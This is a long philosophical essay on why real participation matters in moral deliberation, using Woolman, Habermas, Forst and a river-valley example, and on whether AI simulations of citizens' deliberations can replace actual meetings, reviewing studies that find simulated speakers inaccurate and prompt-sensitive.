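Kitcher credits much past moral progress to "the few heroic figures" who were relatively free of the faults of their time. One of the innovators he discusses is the Quaker John Woolman, whose unease over a bill of sale came up earlier. Woolman's *Journal*, published in 1774, two years after his death, records many arguments he heard from other people. On a journey through Virginia in 1757, he met a man who said that black people descended from Cain and that their colour was the mark God had put on him. Woolman answered that, according to the Bible, only Noah's family survived the flood, and Noah came from the line of Cain's brother Seth. Others told him that wars in Africa made it a kindness to carry people away. He replied that buyers who really acted out of compassion would treat the people they bought kindly.

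Kitcher emphasises this side of Woolman. Woolman knew that many learned and pious people thought the suffering of slaves didn't matter morally, and he saw that he had to address their arguments as well as report his own feelings. He also left the decision to others. In 1758 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the governing body of the region's Quakers, barred members from its business meetings if they bought or sold slaves, and it sent Woolman and several others to visit slaveholders. In 1776 it forbade members to own slaves at all.

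Enslaved people hardly speak in the journal. Woolman doesn't name the woman in the bill of sale. He writes with feeling about hunger and ragged clothing, and when he stayed with slaveholders he tried to pay the people who had served him. But he never fully describes any enslaved person, with a history, opinions and a side in the argument. A Quaker journal recorded its author's religious life, so he may have listened to much that he never wrote down.

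If Woolman's journal fairly represents his conversations, he reached the right conclusion about slavery while mostly leaving out the people it harmed most. So people can sometimes discover that a norm is wrong without everyone it affects taking part. For example, they could see that an owner had no right to sell a particular woman without knowing her hopes.

Her hopes would have mattered more when the Quakers later had to decide what they owed the people they freed, such as wages for past work, land, or a place in the meeting. Nearly eighty years after the 1758 decision, Sarah Mapps Douglass, a black teacher who attended Quaker worship in Philadelphia, described a bench that the meeting set apart for black people. The bench shows that a community can correct a terrible rule and still not treat the people it wronged as equals, though it would be unfair to blame Woolman's silences for the bench.

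### What only the fisher can report

The Quakers' case suggests that leaving people out can do several kinds of damage. Participation can give the others information, shape the participants' own views, give authority to a decision through their consent, and show them respect. Participation may be evidence that a norm is correct, part of what makes the norm correct, or a separate requirement on how to treat people, and its role may differ across these four functions.

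The most familiar reason to include people is the information they can provide. *Democratic Theory as Practice*, a dissertation on the role of social research in democracy, argues that a citizen can't know what she thinks is best for other people unless she listens to their reasons. It adds that someone who cares about her neighbours therefore has an interest of her own in hearing them.

Iris Marion Young argued that imagining other people's perspectives is a poor replacement for listening to them. Her 1997 essay *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* describes a telephone survey that Oregon officials used when deciding which treatments public health insurance should cover. When asked to imagine using a wheelchair, many able-bodied people said they would rather be dead, though people who use wheelchairs generally think their lives are well worth living. The respondents had tried to imagine someone else's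 life but projected their own fears onto it.

Young criticised Benhabib's version of discourse ethics, which asks people to reverse perspectives. Her example raises the same problem for Kitcher's hope that people will enter into one another's points of view. She thought each person's position has a history that nobody else can step into, so people should ask questions and expect the answers to surprise them.

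This is a strong argument for asking the fisher, but a weaker one for having her at the meeting, because someone else can pass on her answer. Dead trout count against a rule whether she reports them herself or a neighbour reads out her letter. As a source of information, participation is evidence of correctness. It is often the best evidence available, but people in the valley need it less as their other sources improve.

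### Views that people form by talking

A fisher may work out what she wants only during the meeting, so nobody could have written it down beforehand. Suppose she has always demanded a higher river level. When a fruit picker asks her in which months, she realises that the young fish need high water for about six weeks and that the rest of the summer matters much less.

If there is a fact about what she would come to want, the schoolteacher might work it out, and the real conversation is again only evidence of it. But there may be no such fact. If somebody had asked about her boat first, she might have ended up wanting a fund for repairs in bad years, and been just as sincere and well informed. In that case, her character and circumstances don't determine which arrangement she would favour after a good conversation, so the schoolteacher couldn't work it out even by knowing them perfectly.

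In such cases, people's participation is part of what makes an arrangement correct. Suppose the six-week rule and the repair fund are both fair to everyone. The valley's people make one of them right for their valley by coming to want it together. This applies only to choices among fair arrangements, so the conversation could not have made it right to ruin the fishers, however it had gone.

Conversation also changes only the people who take part. Suppose the growers deliberate for a month on behalf of absent fishers and correctly conclude that the fishers would accept the halving rule after a month's discussion. The fishers haven't had that discussion, so many of them reject the rule when they hear about it. Habermas concedes that even people who reach agreement in discourse may not act on it, since they can be convinced and still be weak-willed. People who have never heard the reasons are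 even less likely to act on them. The growers would then have to enforce a good rule on people who saw no point in it.

### Contracts that nobody made

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the classic objection to treating imagined consent as binding. In *The Original Position*, a 1973 essay on Rawls, he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a pale form of an actual one. In his example, he owns a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday, when he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court should not make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday.

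Dworkin also explained why people appeal to imagined agreements anyway. Two people playing poker find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other, who is winning, refuses. The first may say, "You would have agreed to this if we had discussed it beforehand." She means that abandoning the hand is so obviously fair that only somebody with money at stake would object. She isn't claiming that he made a promise, and she could have made her point without mentioning agreement.

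If the schoolteacher wrote to the farmers that they were now bound by the agreement they would have made, each could reply, as the owner of the painting could, that he never agreed. A farmer may still be obliged to leave water in the river because taking it would ruin the fishers, but the imaginary agreement adds nothing to that obligation. Dworkin's objection therefore does little harm to Scanlon's view, since Scanlon never claimed that people had promised to follow the principles they could not reasonably reject.

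The objection matters more when several rules would be fair, as with the caps from 45 to 50 percent. Suppose the schoolteacher merely calculates that the valley would have agreed on 47. A farmer who takes 49 has then broken no agreement and harmed nobody unfairly. The right limit is 47 only if the residents agree on it or an authority entitled to decide for them chooses it. Actual consent can therefore be part of what makes a particular rule correct, but it can't be the basis of the duty not to ruin the fishers, since a stranger who buys a farm next year has that duty without having agreed to anything.

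Habermas raises the more painful case of people whom past injustice killed or degraded. He asks whether it is "obscene" for those who now benefit from the injustice to expect the victims' posthumous consent to norms that seem justified today, and he leaves the question unanswered. Suppose the ancestors of the upstream farmers drove another people off the land. Even if the farmers are right that those people would have accepted the halving rule, they can't decently say that the dead agreed to it, and more historical evidence would not change that. The victims' descendants can't consent for the dead either, though they can speak for themselves.

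### People who are owed an answer

The German political philosopher Rainer Forst offers an explanation of what is wrong with deciding for people, even when the decision is good. In *The Right to Justification*, Forst (2012) describes human beings as creatures who give one another reasons and expect reasons in return. He bases political and social justice on a single right, the right not to live under laws or institutions that nobody can adequately justify to those affected. In his view, the victim of injustice is primarily the person who doesn't "count" when others decide how to produce and distribute goods, and only secondarily the person who ends up with too few of them.

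Forst contrasts this with the view that justice only requires everyone to get the right share. On that view, a correctly programmed distribution machine could bring about justice. In the valley, it might be a set of automatic sluice gates that gave each farm exactly the water a fair conversation would have given it. Forst rejects the machine, partly because it would make people passive recipients of something they should achieve themselves. He also thinks that people can establish claims to goods only by justifying them to one another, so a machine would have no ready-made claims to apply. And anyone who looks only at shares will miss the difference between a fisher ruined by drought and one ruined by growers who took her water. Both need help, but the second is also a victim of injustice.

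The argument about claims is the hardest of these to accept. It would make participation part of correctness, but the fisher's claim not to lose her livelihood seems to exist before anybody meets to discuss it. Forst himself starts from a right that people have before any procedure begins. The argument about passive recipients is stronger because it applies even if every share is perfect. It makes participation a separate requirement on how people treat one another. A council that excludes the fishers and then sets a ruinous cap has wronged them twice, and remedying one wrong would not make up for the other.

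McCarthy finds the same idea in Habermas, whose theory expresses equal respect for individuals by giving each participant the right to answer yes or no. This right matters even to a person whose answer everybody can predict. For example, if a man steals his neighbour's ballot and marks it exactly as she would have, he wrongs her even though the count is correct.

But respect can't require everyone to take part in everything. Forst writes of norms that govern people's lives in a "justified or justifiable way", and a rule can be justifiable before anyone has justified it. Most people in the valley would be annoyed if they had to attend a meeting about every culvert, and they may be happy to leave such things to someone they trust.

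We can apply the conversational test to the question of how much participation people are owed. Under one possible norm, anyone who correctly works out what people would accept, whether a schoolteacher or an AI system, may impose it on them without asking. If everybody followed this norm, people would live under rules they had never had a chance to question. They would have to trust claims of accuracy that they couldn't check and that powerful people would find very convenient to make. The fishers and the growers could hardly accept this. The growers, for instance, can't be sure that the next person to work out what everyone wants will understand orchards.

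The norm therefore fails under (U), although (U) requires only that people *could* accept a norm. If the schoolteacher's notebooks are as accurate as she thinks, they should record that her neighbours refuse to be governed by them. Someone who thinks hypothetical agreement is enough to make a norm correct can still conclude, by that standard, that people have a right to take part in actual decisions. The test also allows sensible exceptions. The residents could accept a rule that lets a flood warden open the gates at night without a meeting, as long as she explains herself the next day. They have much less reason to let one person decide permanently who gets the water.

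## How accurately can an AI simulate a deliberation among real people?

Suppose the valley replaces the schoolteacher with an AI system. The system uses a file on each of the 650 residents to generate a simulated deliberation, with an artificial speaker standing in for each resident, and reports that everybody could accept the halving rule. Researchers have compared smaller simulated deliberations with surveys and real assemblies. The artificial speakers argue politely and give sensible reasons, but so far their opinions have mostly failed to match those of the people they stood for, or to change in the same way.

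### Four roles for an AI system

An AI system can take four roles in a deliberation, and success in one is little evidence of success in another.

An AI mediator works for people who are present. The farmers and fishers write down what they think, the AI drafts a proposal, and they accept it, reject it or ask for changes. If the draft misstates the fishers' view, they can say so.

An AI used as a predictor estimates what people would say if asked, or after talking to one another. Anyone can check the estimate by asking them.

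An AI acting as a representative might speak at a meeting for a fisher who is at sea. The others answer it as they would answer her and may change their views as a result, so a mistake by the AI can spread to them before she gets home.

As a participant, the AI offers its own arguments and doesn't speak for anyone in the valley. The others judge its arguments on their merits, not on how closely they resemble anyone's opinion.

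In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) draws a simpler line between tools, whose output people use in their own reasoning, and "epistemic agents", whose contributions count as reasoning in their own right. Flechtner accepts AI systems as tools for translating, summarising or prompting people to reflect, but thinks the evidence doesn't justify treating them as agents. The council can easily cross this line without noticing, for example by starting to treat a summary of the fishers' letters as the fishers' answer.

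### How to build a simulated meeting

Most simulations use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more, which can answer in an assigned role. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, began with 640 profiles of invented Koreans. Each profile listed age, sex, region, education, occupation and household, followed by a short life story. They sent the model one profile at a time and told it to answer as that person.

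The model first answered a policy question privately as each of six speakers. The speakers then took turns for three rounds. At each turn, the model received the speaker's profile, the question and everything said so far, and wrote two to four sentences. After each round, every speaker answered the question privately again, and the final answers were the outcome.

A profile can also describe a moral outlook instead of a person. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) built a system called ADEPT, whose speakers included a consequentialist, a disability-rights advocate and an intensive-care nurse. Zohny wrote out each speaker's main principle, its typical questions and the kinds of argument it should avoid.

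| | Zohny | Flechtner | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Six moral or professional outlooks | Five, without profiles in the main study | Six, with personal profiles |
| Discussion | Opening statements and rebuttals | Two rounds | Three rounds |
| Final judgement | Secret ballot on four policies | Ratings of reasons and a ranking of policies | Choice between two positions |
| Models | OpenAI's o3 | Five families, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 |
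| Human comparison | None | 407 members of twelve citizens' assemblies | National surveys and one deliberative poll |

### Polite speakers with similar views

Flechtner's evidence comes from 1,980 runs, of which 1,320 included a discussion. An automated measure scored the discussions from 0 to 4 for justification, respect and engagement with other speakers. The simulated groups averaged 2.94 and people in a European deliberative poll averaged 2.98, so the transcripts alone give little reason to doubt the simulation's accuracy.

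Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who share reasons also share preferences. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings, then take the gap between the two. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap. Suppose two participants' ratings correlate at 0.8 but their rankings at 0.3. The gap is 0.5 and the index is 0. If discussion raises the correlation between their rankings to 0.7, the index rises to 0.8. Two people who disagree about everything can also score well if they disagree about policies as much as about reasons.

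Real assemblies raised this index by 0.099 on average. Simulated groups with detailed instructions on how to deliberate raised it by 0.029, and the margin of error included zero. They did best on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, but their scores fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. The simulated speakers also began with much more similar views, with an average distance between their survey answers of about 6.5, compared with 18.8 among people. Discussion brought the people's views closer together and moved the simulated speakers' views slightly apart.

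The similarity is less surprising given that the speakers in the main study had no profiles, and most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions. The result is therefore some evidence that language models would bring few different views to a meeting as participants, but it is little evidence of how well they could play particular people.

A pilot of 60 discussions addressed that question more directly. Flechtner sorted real assembly members into five clusters by their opinions and gave each simulated speaker the outlook of one cluster. The starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the index did not improve. Only the speakers' views of the considerations converged, whereas in the human assemblies policy rankings had converged more than those views.

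The way Flechtner filled the seats may explain some of this. On one topic the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, but each cluster got one speaker, so a single person's outlook filled a fifth of the seats. This is a reasonable way to represent every perspective but a poor way to predict what the original group would do. The models also came from the GPT-5.1 generation, so their scores don't show how newer models would perform.

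### Whose opinions do they have?

Jang and colleagues tested whether a model given profiles of citizens expresses the opinions that real citizens hold. They asked their 640 simulated citizens eight questions from two Korean national surveys and compared the answers with those of about 3,000 real people per survey. With GPT-6-sol, the share choosing a given position differed from the real share by 31 percentage points on average. For example, 53 percent of real respondents preferred loosening income limits on housing loans to reserving more housing for young families, but 98 percent of the simulated ones did. The other five models were off by 23 to 31 points.

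GPT-6-sol was off by 41 points with no profile and by 30 when given age, sex, education and region. Adding the life story didn't help, leaving the error at 31 points. The model also did no better than chance at telling which of two groups was more in favour of a policy. It was right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with ten ties.

The simulated citizens were also too much alike within each group. When Jang and colleagues used the original questionnaires, respondents picked their top two from eight or nine options. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair between 4 and 8 percent of the time, while two simulated people did so 46 or 47 percent of the time. Angelina Wang and colleagues warned in 2025 that language models can misrepresent identity groups and make their members seem too alike when they replace human participants. The Korean figures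 show this excess similarity in the population generally, so they don't establish that it is worse for minorities.

Flattening would still harm people with unusual views most. Suppose nineteen fishers worry about their income and one worries about a spawning ground that only her family knows about. A simulation that gives all twenty the typical fisher's opinion will be right about nineteen, but it will miss the twentieth fisher's objection, which can defeat the rule under Habermas's universalization principle (U).

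A model can do better if it knows more about each person. In 2024 the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use the interviews to answer surveys in their place. The model's answers matched theirs 85 percent as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. That is encouraging for predicting survey answers, but the study did not test whether a model can predict what people would say after arguing with their neighbours.

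### Do the speakers listen to one another?

Between 35 and 50 percent of Jang and colleagues' simulated speakers changed sides during a discussion. To test whether this was persuasion, the researchers ran the same groups again for three rounds, with each speaker seeing only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models, the isolated groups reached nearly the same result as the groups that had talked. Discussion did have some effect in individual groups, mostly on the one question that had divided the speakers from the start.

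The prompt's wording had a far larger effect. When the researchers added one line reminding each speaker which side it had chosen at the start, the share who changed sides fell from nearly half to between 0 and 15 percent, depending on the model. Someone simulating the river meeting could therefore make speakers change sides or hold their positions by deleting or adding a sentence, and either transcript would look reasonable.

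This makes Zohny's results hard to interpret. ADEPT's speakers had to choose a policy for an English health system with 32 ventilators and 58 patients who needed one. Zohny ran two debates with panels of six. Four speakers were the same in both. The other two were a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist in the first debate, and a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser in the second. Both panels voted four to two to allocate ventilators by prognosis, break ties with a weighted lottery, and not take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

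However, the majorities contained different speakers. In the first debate, the nurse and the consequentialist voted to allow removal because it would save more lives. In the second, they joined the majority after the legal adviser argued that no English authority supported removing treatment to help a third party. The consequentialist now counted lawsuits, lost public trust and harm to staff against removal. The virtue ethicist left the majority and voted for a policy without the lottery. Only the disability-rights advocate voted the same way both times.

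Zohny concludes that the choice of moral perspectives can materially change a debate, which is plausible and consistent with how the arguments changed. But Zohny reports only one debate per panel, and the model's answers vary between runs, so some votes might have changed even with the same six speakers. Repeating each debate fifty times would show how much of the difference came from the panel. The study also has no human panel for comparison, so it can't show whether real nurses or lawyers would have argued this way. An ethics committee might still find an argument in the transcripts that it had missed.

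### The Shin-Kori comparison

The most direct comparison with a real deliberation uses a 2017 poll on whether South Korea should resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The poll's panel answered a survey, studied arguments from both sides, and met for three days. Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated speakers from records of real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The speakers read short summaries of both sides, then talked in groups of six.

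The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| | At the start | After reading | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

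The real panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. A forecast that the panel's opening split would never change would have been much closer than any of the simulations. The models did have some accurate information about Korean politics. Where two groups of real respondents clearly differed, the models identified the more favourable group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. All six could also give the real panel's recommendation when Jang and colleagues asked them directly. Renaming the reactors to make the case harder to recognise brought none of the models more than two points closer to the panel.

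The researchers also showed each speaker an argument against its current position and varied only the argument's label. GPT-6-sol's speakers switched sides 93 percent of the time when the argument was labeled as their own earlier statement, 75 percent when it had no label, 34 percent when it was labeled as an expert's, and 18 percent when it was labeled as another participant's. It would be testimonial injustice if the fishers' arguments lost most of their force because fishers had made them. The label "another participant" alone had a similar effect on the simulated speakers.

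The simulations did badly, but the test limited them in several ways. The schoolteacher couldn't predict much from five facts about a stranger either. The summaries were a few sentences long, whereas the real panel heard and questioned experts. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and several of the six models were small and inexpensive. A stronger model with long interviews and the full study materials might do much better, but nobody has run that comparison.

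### Twenty verdicts at once

A test that requires everyone's acceptance magnifies small errors. Suppose all twenty fishers could accept the halving rule, and a simulation predicts each one's verdict with 95 percent accuracy. If its errors are independent, it gets all twenty right only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). Otherwise it reports at least one objection that nobody has. With 99 percent accuracy, it gets all twenty right 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). For all 650 residents, even a simulation with 99 percent accuracy would get every verdict right only about once in 700 attempts.

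Independent errors mostly make the simulation underreport unanimous acceptance. If one of the twenty fishers would object, it reports unanimous acceptance only when it predicts her response wrongly and the other nineteen correctly, which happens about 2 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.95¹⁹).

But when one model plays all twenty fishers, its errors are unlikely to be independent. It may have learned from texts whose authors thought of fishing as just a job, and so overestimate how readily all the fishers would accept compensation. In the extreme case, it is right about all twenty 95 percent of the time and wrong about all twenty the rest of the time. Each prediction is still 95 percent accurate, but the chance that all twenty are correct is also 95 percent, compared with 36 percent if the errors were independent.

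The remaining failures are much more dangerous. If all twenty fishers would reject a rule, one time in twenty this simulation predicts that all of them would accept it, with no objection to make anyone suspicious. If the errors were independent, this would almost never happen. If we know only that each prediction is 95 percent accurate, the chance that the whole list is right could be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent, depending on how the errors are related.

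Repeating the simulation, or running it with another company's model, helps only if the errors differ from those in the first run. In the Shin-Kori comparison, models from several developers disagreed widely at the start but all ended on the wrong side.

### The Habermas Machine

Mediation is less prone to these errors because real people give the verdicts. The best-known mediation system is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in 2024. According to The Living Library's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, it was designed to write group statements that would get the highest possible approval ratings.

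About five people each privately write a few sentences answering a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model predicts from each person's answer how much they would like each draft. The system uses these predictions to rank the drafts for each person, then combines the rankings as if they were votes in an election. The participants see one or more of the winning drafts, rank them, and write criticisms of the group's favourite. The system then drafts revised statements, and the participants vote again.

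*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes how the developers trained the second model. Participants ranked sets of four statements, and the model learned to score each statement so as to reproduce those rankings. The predicted probability that a person prefers a statement with score *a* to one with score *b* is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). If a fisher's predicted scores for two drafts are 2 and 1, there is about a 73 percent predicted chance that she prefers the first. This small, specially trained model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model of the time. The comparison shows that training on real choices helped, but it doesn't show how well a current general model would do.

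The trials involved more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterward, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. The LessWrong explainer points out, however, that the human mediators were untrained, came from the same pool as the participants, and were about as good as the machine at increasing agreement. The trials therefore show that the machine can draft statements people like, and much faster than a person can, but not that it would do better than an experienced mediator.

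In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects mainly that the participants never argue with one another. They write and vote alone, so nobody has to answer a question or defend a reason. Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine is designed to produce agreement and cannot conclude that people's positions are irreconcilable. In the trials, a language model generated the questions from the designers' examples, and the designers removed any they thought likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández grants, however, that a group could use the tool on its own questions.

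Henrik Skaug Sætra adds in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that the trials did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but raises concerns about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality such a machine implies.

The machine's developers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), concede in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that private, anonymous participation gives people little chance to build trust or empathy. They also report that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure. On agreement, they reply that a group statement can record remaining disagreements, and that the machine's drafts are proposals for people to accept or reject. This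 answers part of the objection, but it doesn't supply the questioning that Habermas wanted, in which a fisher might find that she can't defend her own account of what she needs.

Tessler and colleagues also worry that the second model may be less accurate at predicting the preferences of some people, such as those who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. Participants might also misstate their opinions to shift the result in their favor. And in a very large group, a machine optimized for approval might write something bland enough for everyone to endorse.

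For large groups, they propose working in stages. A thousand residents could form a hundred tables of ten, and the machine would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of tables, and finally among the clusters. People could inspect the statement at every stage. But the views of small groups could be lost early. If the valley seated its 650 residents at random at tables of ten, about three fishers in four would be the only fisher at their table. The organisers would need to pass unresolved objections to the next stage along with the agreed statements.

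### How to test a simulation

A proper test would record the simulation's predictions before the real deliberation begins. Suppose the valley is about to debate a new rule on wells. The researchers interview the residents, with their permission, and choose the model, the prompts, the number of runs and the way of combining the results. They then give a sealed forecast to someone independent. The forecast covers how likely each person is to accept the rule before and after the discussion, what reasons each will give, and who will change their minds and why. The residents don't see it until after the deliberation, because some might follow it and others defy it.

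People in the valley then deliberate, ideally in several separate groups. Real groups can reach different conclusions from the same starting point, so a simulation shouldn't be expected to match one group more closely than another human group would. The researchers should also ask people the same questions twice, some days apart, to see how stable their answers are.

When the researchers compare verdicts, they should count missed objections separately from invented ones. An invented objection leads to an unnecessary conversation, but a missed one could lead to a rule that somebody had good grounds to reject. To compare reasons, they could show each fisher what her simulated counterpart said and ask whether she would endorse it. They also need to check that the same people changed their minds in the simulation as in reality, because a simulation could match the final split and still be wrong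 about how individuals reached their views. In the Shin-Kori poll, the split between the two sides barely moved during the final session, but the share of undecided people fell from 36 percent in the first survey to 3 percent in the last.

The forecast should also be more accurate than simple baselines, such as assuming that nobody will change sides or running a simulation whose speakers can't hear one another. Otherwise, simulating the conversation hasn't improved the forecast.

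It takes many trials to establish high accuracy. A simulation that was only 99 percent accurate would get 300 independent predictions in a row right about 5 percent of the time, so a perfect run of 300 would only just show that accuracy was above 99 percent. Predictions about 300 people at one meeting would provide much less evidence, because the people influence one another and the same model simulates them all. Researchers would need to test the simulation on many meetings about different questions, and repeat at least some of the tests when the model changed.

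Even then, they would have tested the simulation against actual meetings. If the growers talk over the fishers and the fishers reluctantly agree, an accurate forecast has to include both. A simulation of the fairer conversation that Habermas and Kitcher describe might predict that the fishers would refuse, and it would be scored as wrong because they agreed at the actual meeting. The valley could test that forecast only by holding a fairer meeting.

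## Would a perfectly accurate simulation meet the standard?

Suppose the valley gets an AI system whose predictions are never wrong. Before anyone in the valley has discussed the halving rule, the system predicts what all 650 residents, and the people who use the spring in the next valley, would say about it if they talked for a month on fair terms with the best available information. It predicts what each of them would learn, who would change sides, and why. It also predicts that everyone would end up accepting the rule, with an exception for young trees and a fund for fruit pickers who lose wages.

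*Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026), a paper about judges and legislators who use AI, counts accuracy among the "easy" problems because people can at least imagine solving it. The "hard" problem is whether law made by an AI could have the legitimacy of law made by people. A similar question about correctness arises in the valley, which is whether a perfectly accurate simulation makes the halving rule right.

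### The case for yes

Kitcher's test is whether an ideal conversation *would* endorse a rule, and the test in Habermas's universalization principle (U) is whether everyone concerned *could* accept it. If the AI correctly predicts that an ideal conversation would end in acceptance, the rule passes both tests even if no actual conversation takes place.

On the constitutive reading, the halving rule is right because people would accept it, and the AI only reports that they would. The AI doesn't make the rule right, any more than a thermometer makes a room warm, so the objection that machines shouldn't make moral rules doesn't apply.

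A real meeting, which may last one evening instead of a month, could easily be a worse guide. If the participants rejected the rule, Kitcher would have to say they were wrong.

If hypothetical agreement is enough to make a norm correct, this argument succeeds. Habermas would resist it. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, the philosopher Paolo Monti (2026) quotes Habermas's statement that discourse ethics "stands or falls" with two assumptions, one of which is that justifying a norm requires a real discourse. Habermas holds this because he thinks only a real exchange can give participants "the knowledge that they have collectively become convinced of something".

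That reason concerns what people know about one another, not whether the rule is right. If everyone believed the AI's prediction, they would all know that a month of talking would convince them. But they would still not be convinced, and a farmer closing his gate in August couldn't count on his neighbours being convinced.

### What the valley still lacks

People who take part in a conversation can inform the others, change their own views, express consent and secure respect. The prediction supplies all the information the conversation would have produced, including what the fishers would have worked out only by talking.

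A perfectly accurate simulation predicts how people's views would change, but it doesn't change them. The fisher who would have come to trust the growers still thinks they are thieves. She could read the transcript, but if each of the 650 residents spoke for five minutes at 150 words a minute, it would run to nearly half a million words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take more than thirty hours. Even if she read it all, she might decide that her simulated counterpart gave in too easily.

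A person whose agreement is simulated has not consented, however accurate the simulation. The Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025) summarises a parallel argument by Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen about judges who use language models to find the "ordinary meaning" of a law. Pruss and Allen think the main problem is that a prediction of many people's judgements replaces the court's own decision about what the law is. Better predictions wouldn't solve that problem, because the court would still not have decided.

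The comparison works for only some parts of the result. Nobody has to decide that ruining twenty fishers is wrong. But there were other fair ways to help the pickers besides a fund, so the residents can complain that the AI's prediction replaced a choice that was theirs to make.

Some of the missing acts affect the verdict itself. Suppose that in the predicted conversation, the owner of the farm furthest upstream admits that he took water at night during the last drought. He apologises to the fisher who lost her boat and promises to paint marks on his gate. She can accept the halving rule only after he has done this. The AI predicts all of this correctly, but the real owner hasn't admitted, apologised for or promised anything.

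The artificial owner can't apologise for him. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, point out that an apology expresses remorse, takes responsibility and repairs trust. Chatbots, they argue, produce text in the form of an apology but are probably not the kind of agents who can make one. Even if they could apologise, the apology would come from the wrong agent. So the fisher doesn't yet have the reason for accepting the rule, and a council that enacted it would be imposing it on someone who could have accepted it only in other circumstances.

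A defender of the AI can answer that the correct result included the apology and the marked gate as well as the rule. This is a good answer, but somebody still has to get the owner to apologise, and an apology he reads out because an AI predicted it won't be worth much to her. In a case like this, at least part of the conversation has to take place before she could accept the rule.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that courts not only find out who broke a rule but are also places where "people's relationships as civic equals are enacted". The same could be true of a meeting about the river. When a fisher questions a large landowner in public and gets an answer, their relationship changes, even if they agree on exactly the rule the AI predicted.

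### Who picks the conversation?

Even a perfect predictor can't identify the rule that good conversation would produce if there is no single such rule. Good conversations in the valley could end in different fair rules, depending on small things such as who speaks first. Suppose the AI correctly predicts 1,000 of them, and 520 end with a cap of 45 percent while 480 end with a cap of 50 percent.

The designer must now decide what the system reports. If it reports the most common result, the cap is 45 percent. If it reports only what all the conversations support, the farms may take up to 50 percent. If it picks one conversation at random, the cap could be either figure. The AI has made no mistake in any of the three cases, yet the two caps differ by 50 cubic metres a day for a farm that ordinarily draws 1,000.

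Before the first prediction, the designer also decides how long the imagined residents talk, how sympathetic they are, and whether the women among them grew up believing that boats are for men. Nobody can call a prediction about "ideal conditions" accurate until those conditions are specified, and Kitcher's and Habermas's descriptions leave much unspecified.

These choices need not produce an unfair rule. But the residents could instead choose between 45 and 50 percent by a vote or a coin toss, and everybody would then know how the choice was made. When the designer chooses, one person decides for 650 others, and the decision looks like a finding. A sensible remedy is to have the AI report the whole range of results, with the settings that led to each, and let the residents choose. The designer would then have much less power, though the residents would again have to meet and decide.

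### How would anyone know?

In the thought experiment, the valley's residents get a correct prediction but no reason to believe it. When an AI proves a theorem, a computer program can check each step, so mathematicians don't have to trust the AI. Flechtner points out that people have confidence in language models' reasoning mainly because of tasks like this, whose answers can be verified. But no existing program can verify a prediction of what a fisher would say after a month of argument.

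So the valley has to keep checking the AI's forecasts against real conversations. Suppose it settles twenty questions a year by prediction. After the AI files its forecasts, the council picks five questions by lot and holds a real deliberation on each. If the AI gets one question in twenty wrong, independently of the others, these checks have about a 23 percent chance of catching a mistake within a year (1 − 0.95⁵) and a 54 percent chance within three years (1 − 0.95¹⁵), so the valley could live under several wrong rules before it noticed a mistake.

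The AI is supposed to predict fairer meetings than the valley usually holds, so the council could also improve some of its real meetings, with more time, trained moderators and protection for tenants who speak up, and see whether the results move towards the AI's predictions. That would be decent evidence. But the valley would have to keep holding careful conversations, and one of the main reasons for using the AI was to avoid that expense.

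### A forecaster or a speaker

Habermas never wrote at length about generative AI, but Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, used his work to ask what language models are when they join a discussion. Habermas had rejected the comparison between minds and computers because human minds develop through life with other people. Monti replied that language models learn from the shared store of language and culture that also shapes human minds. He was therefore willing to call the models authors, but their competence is derivative because it depends on claims people made in the training texts. He concluded that the humans who develop, use and spread these systems are jointly responsible for disclosing that an AI wrote a text and for checking its claims.

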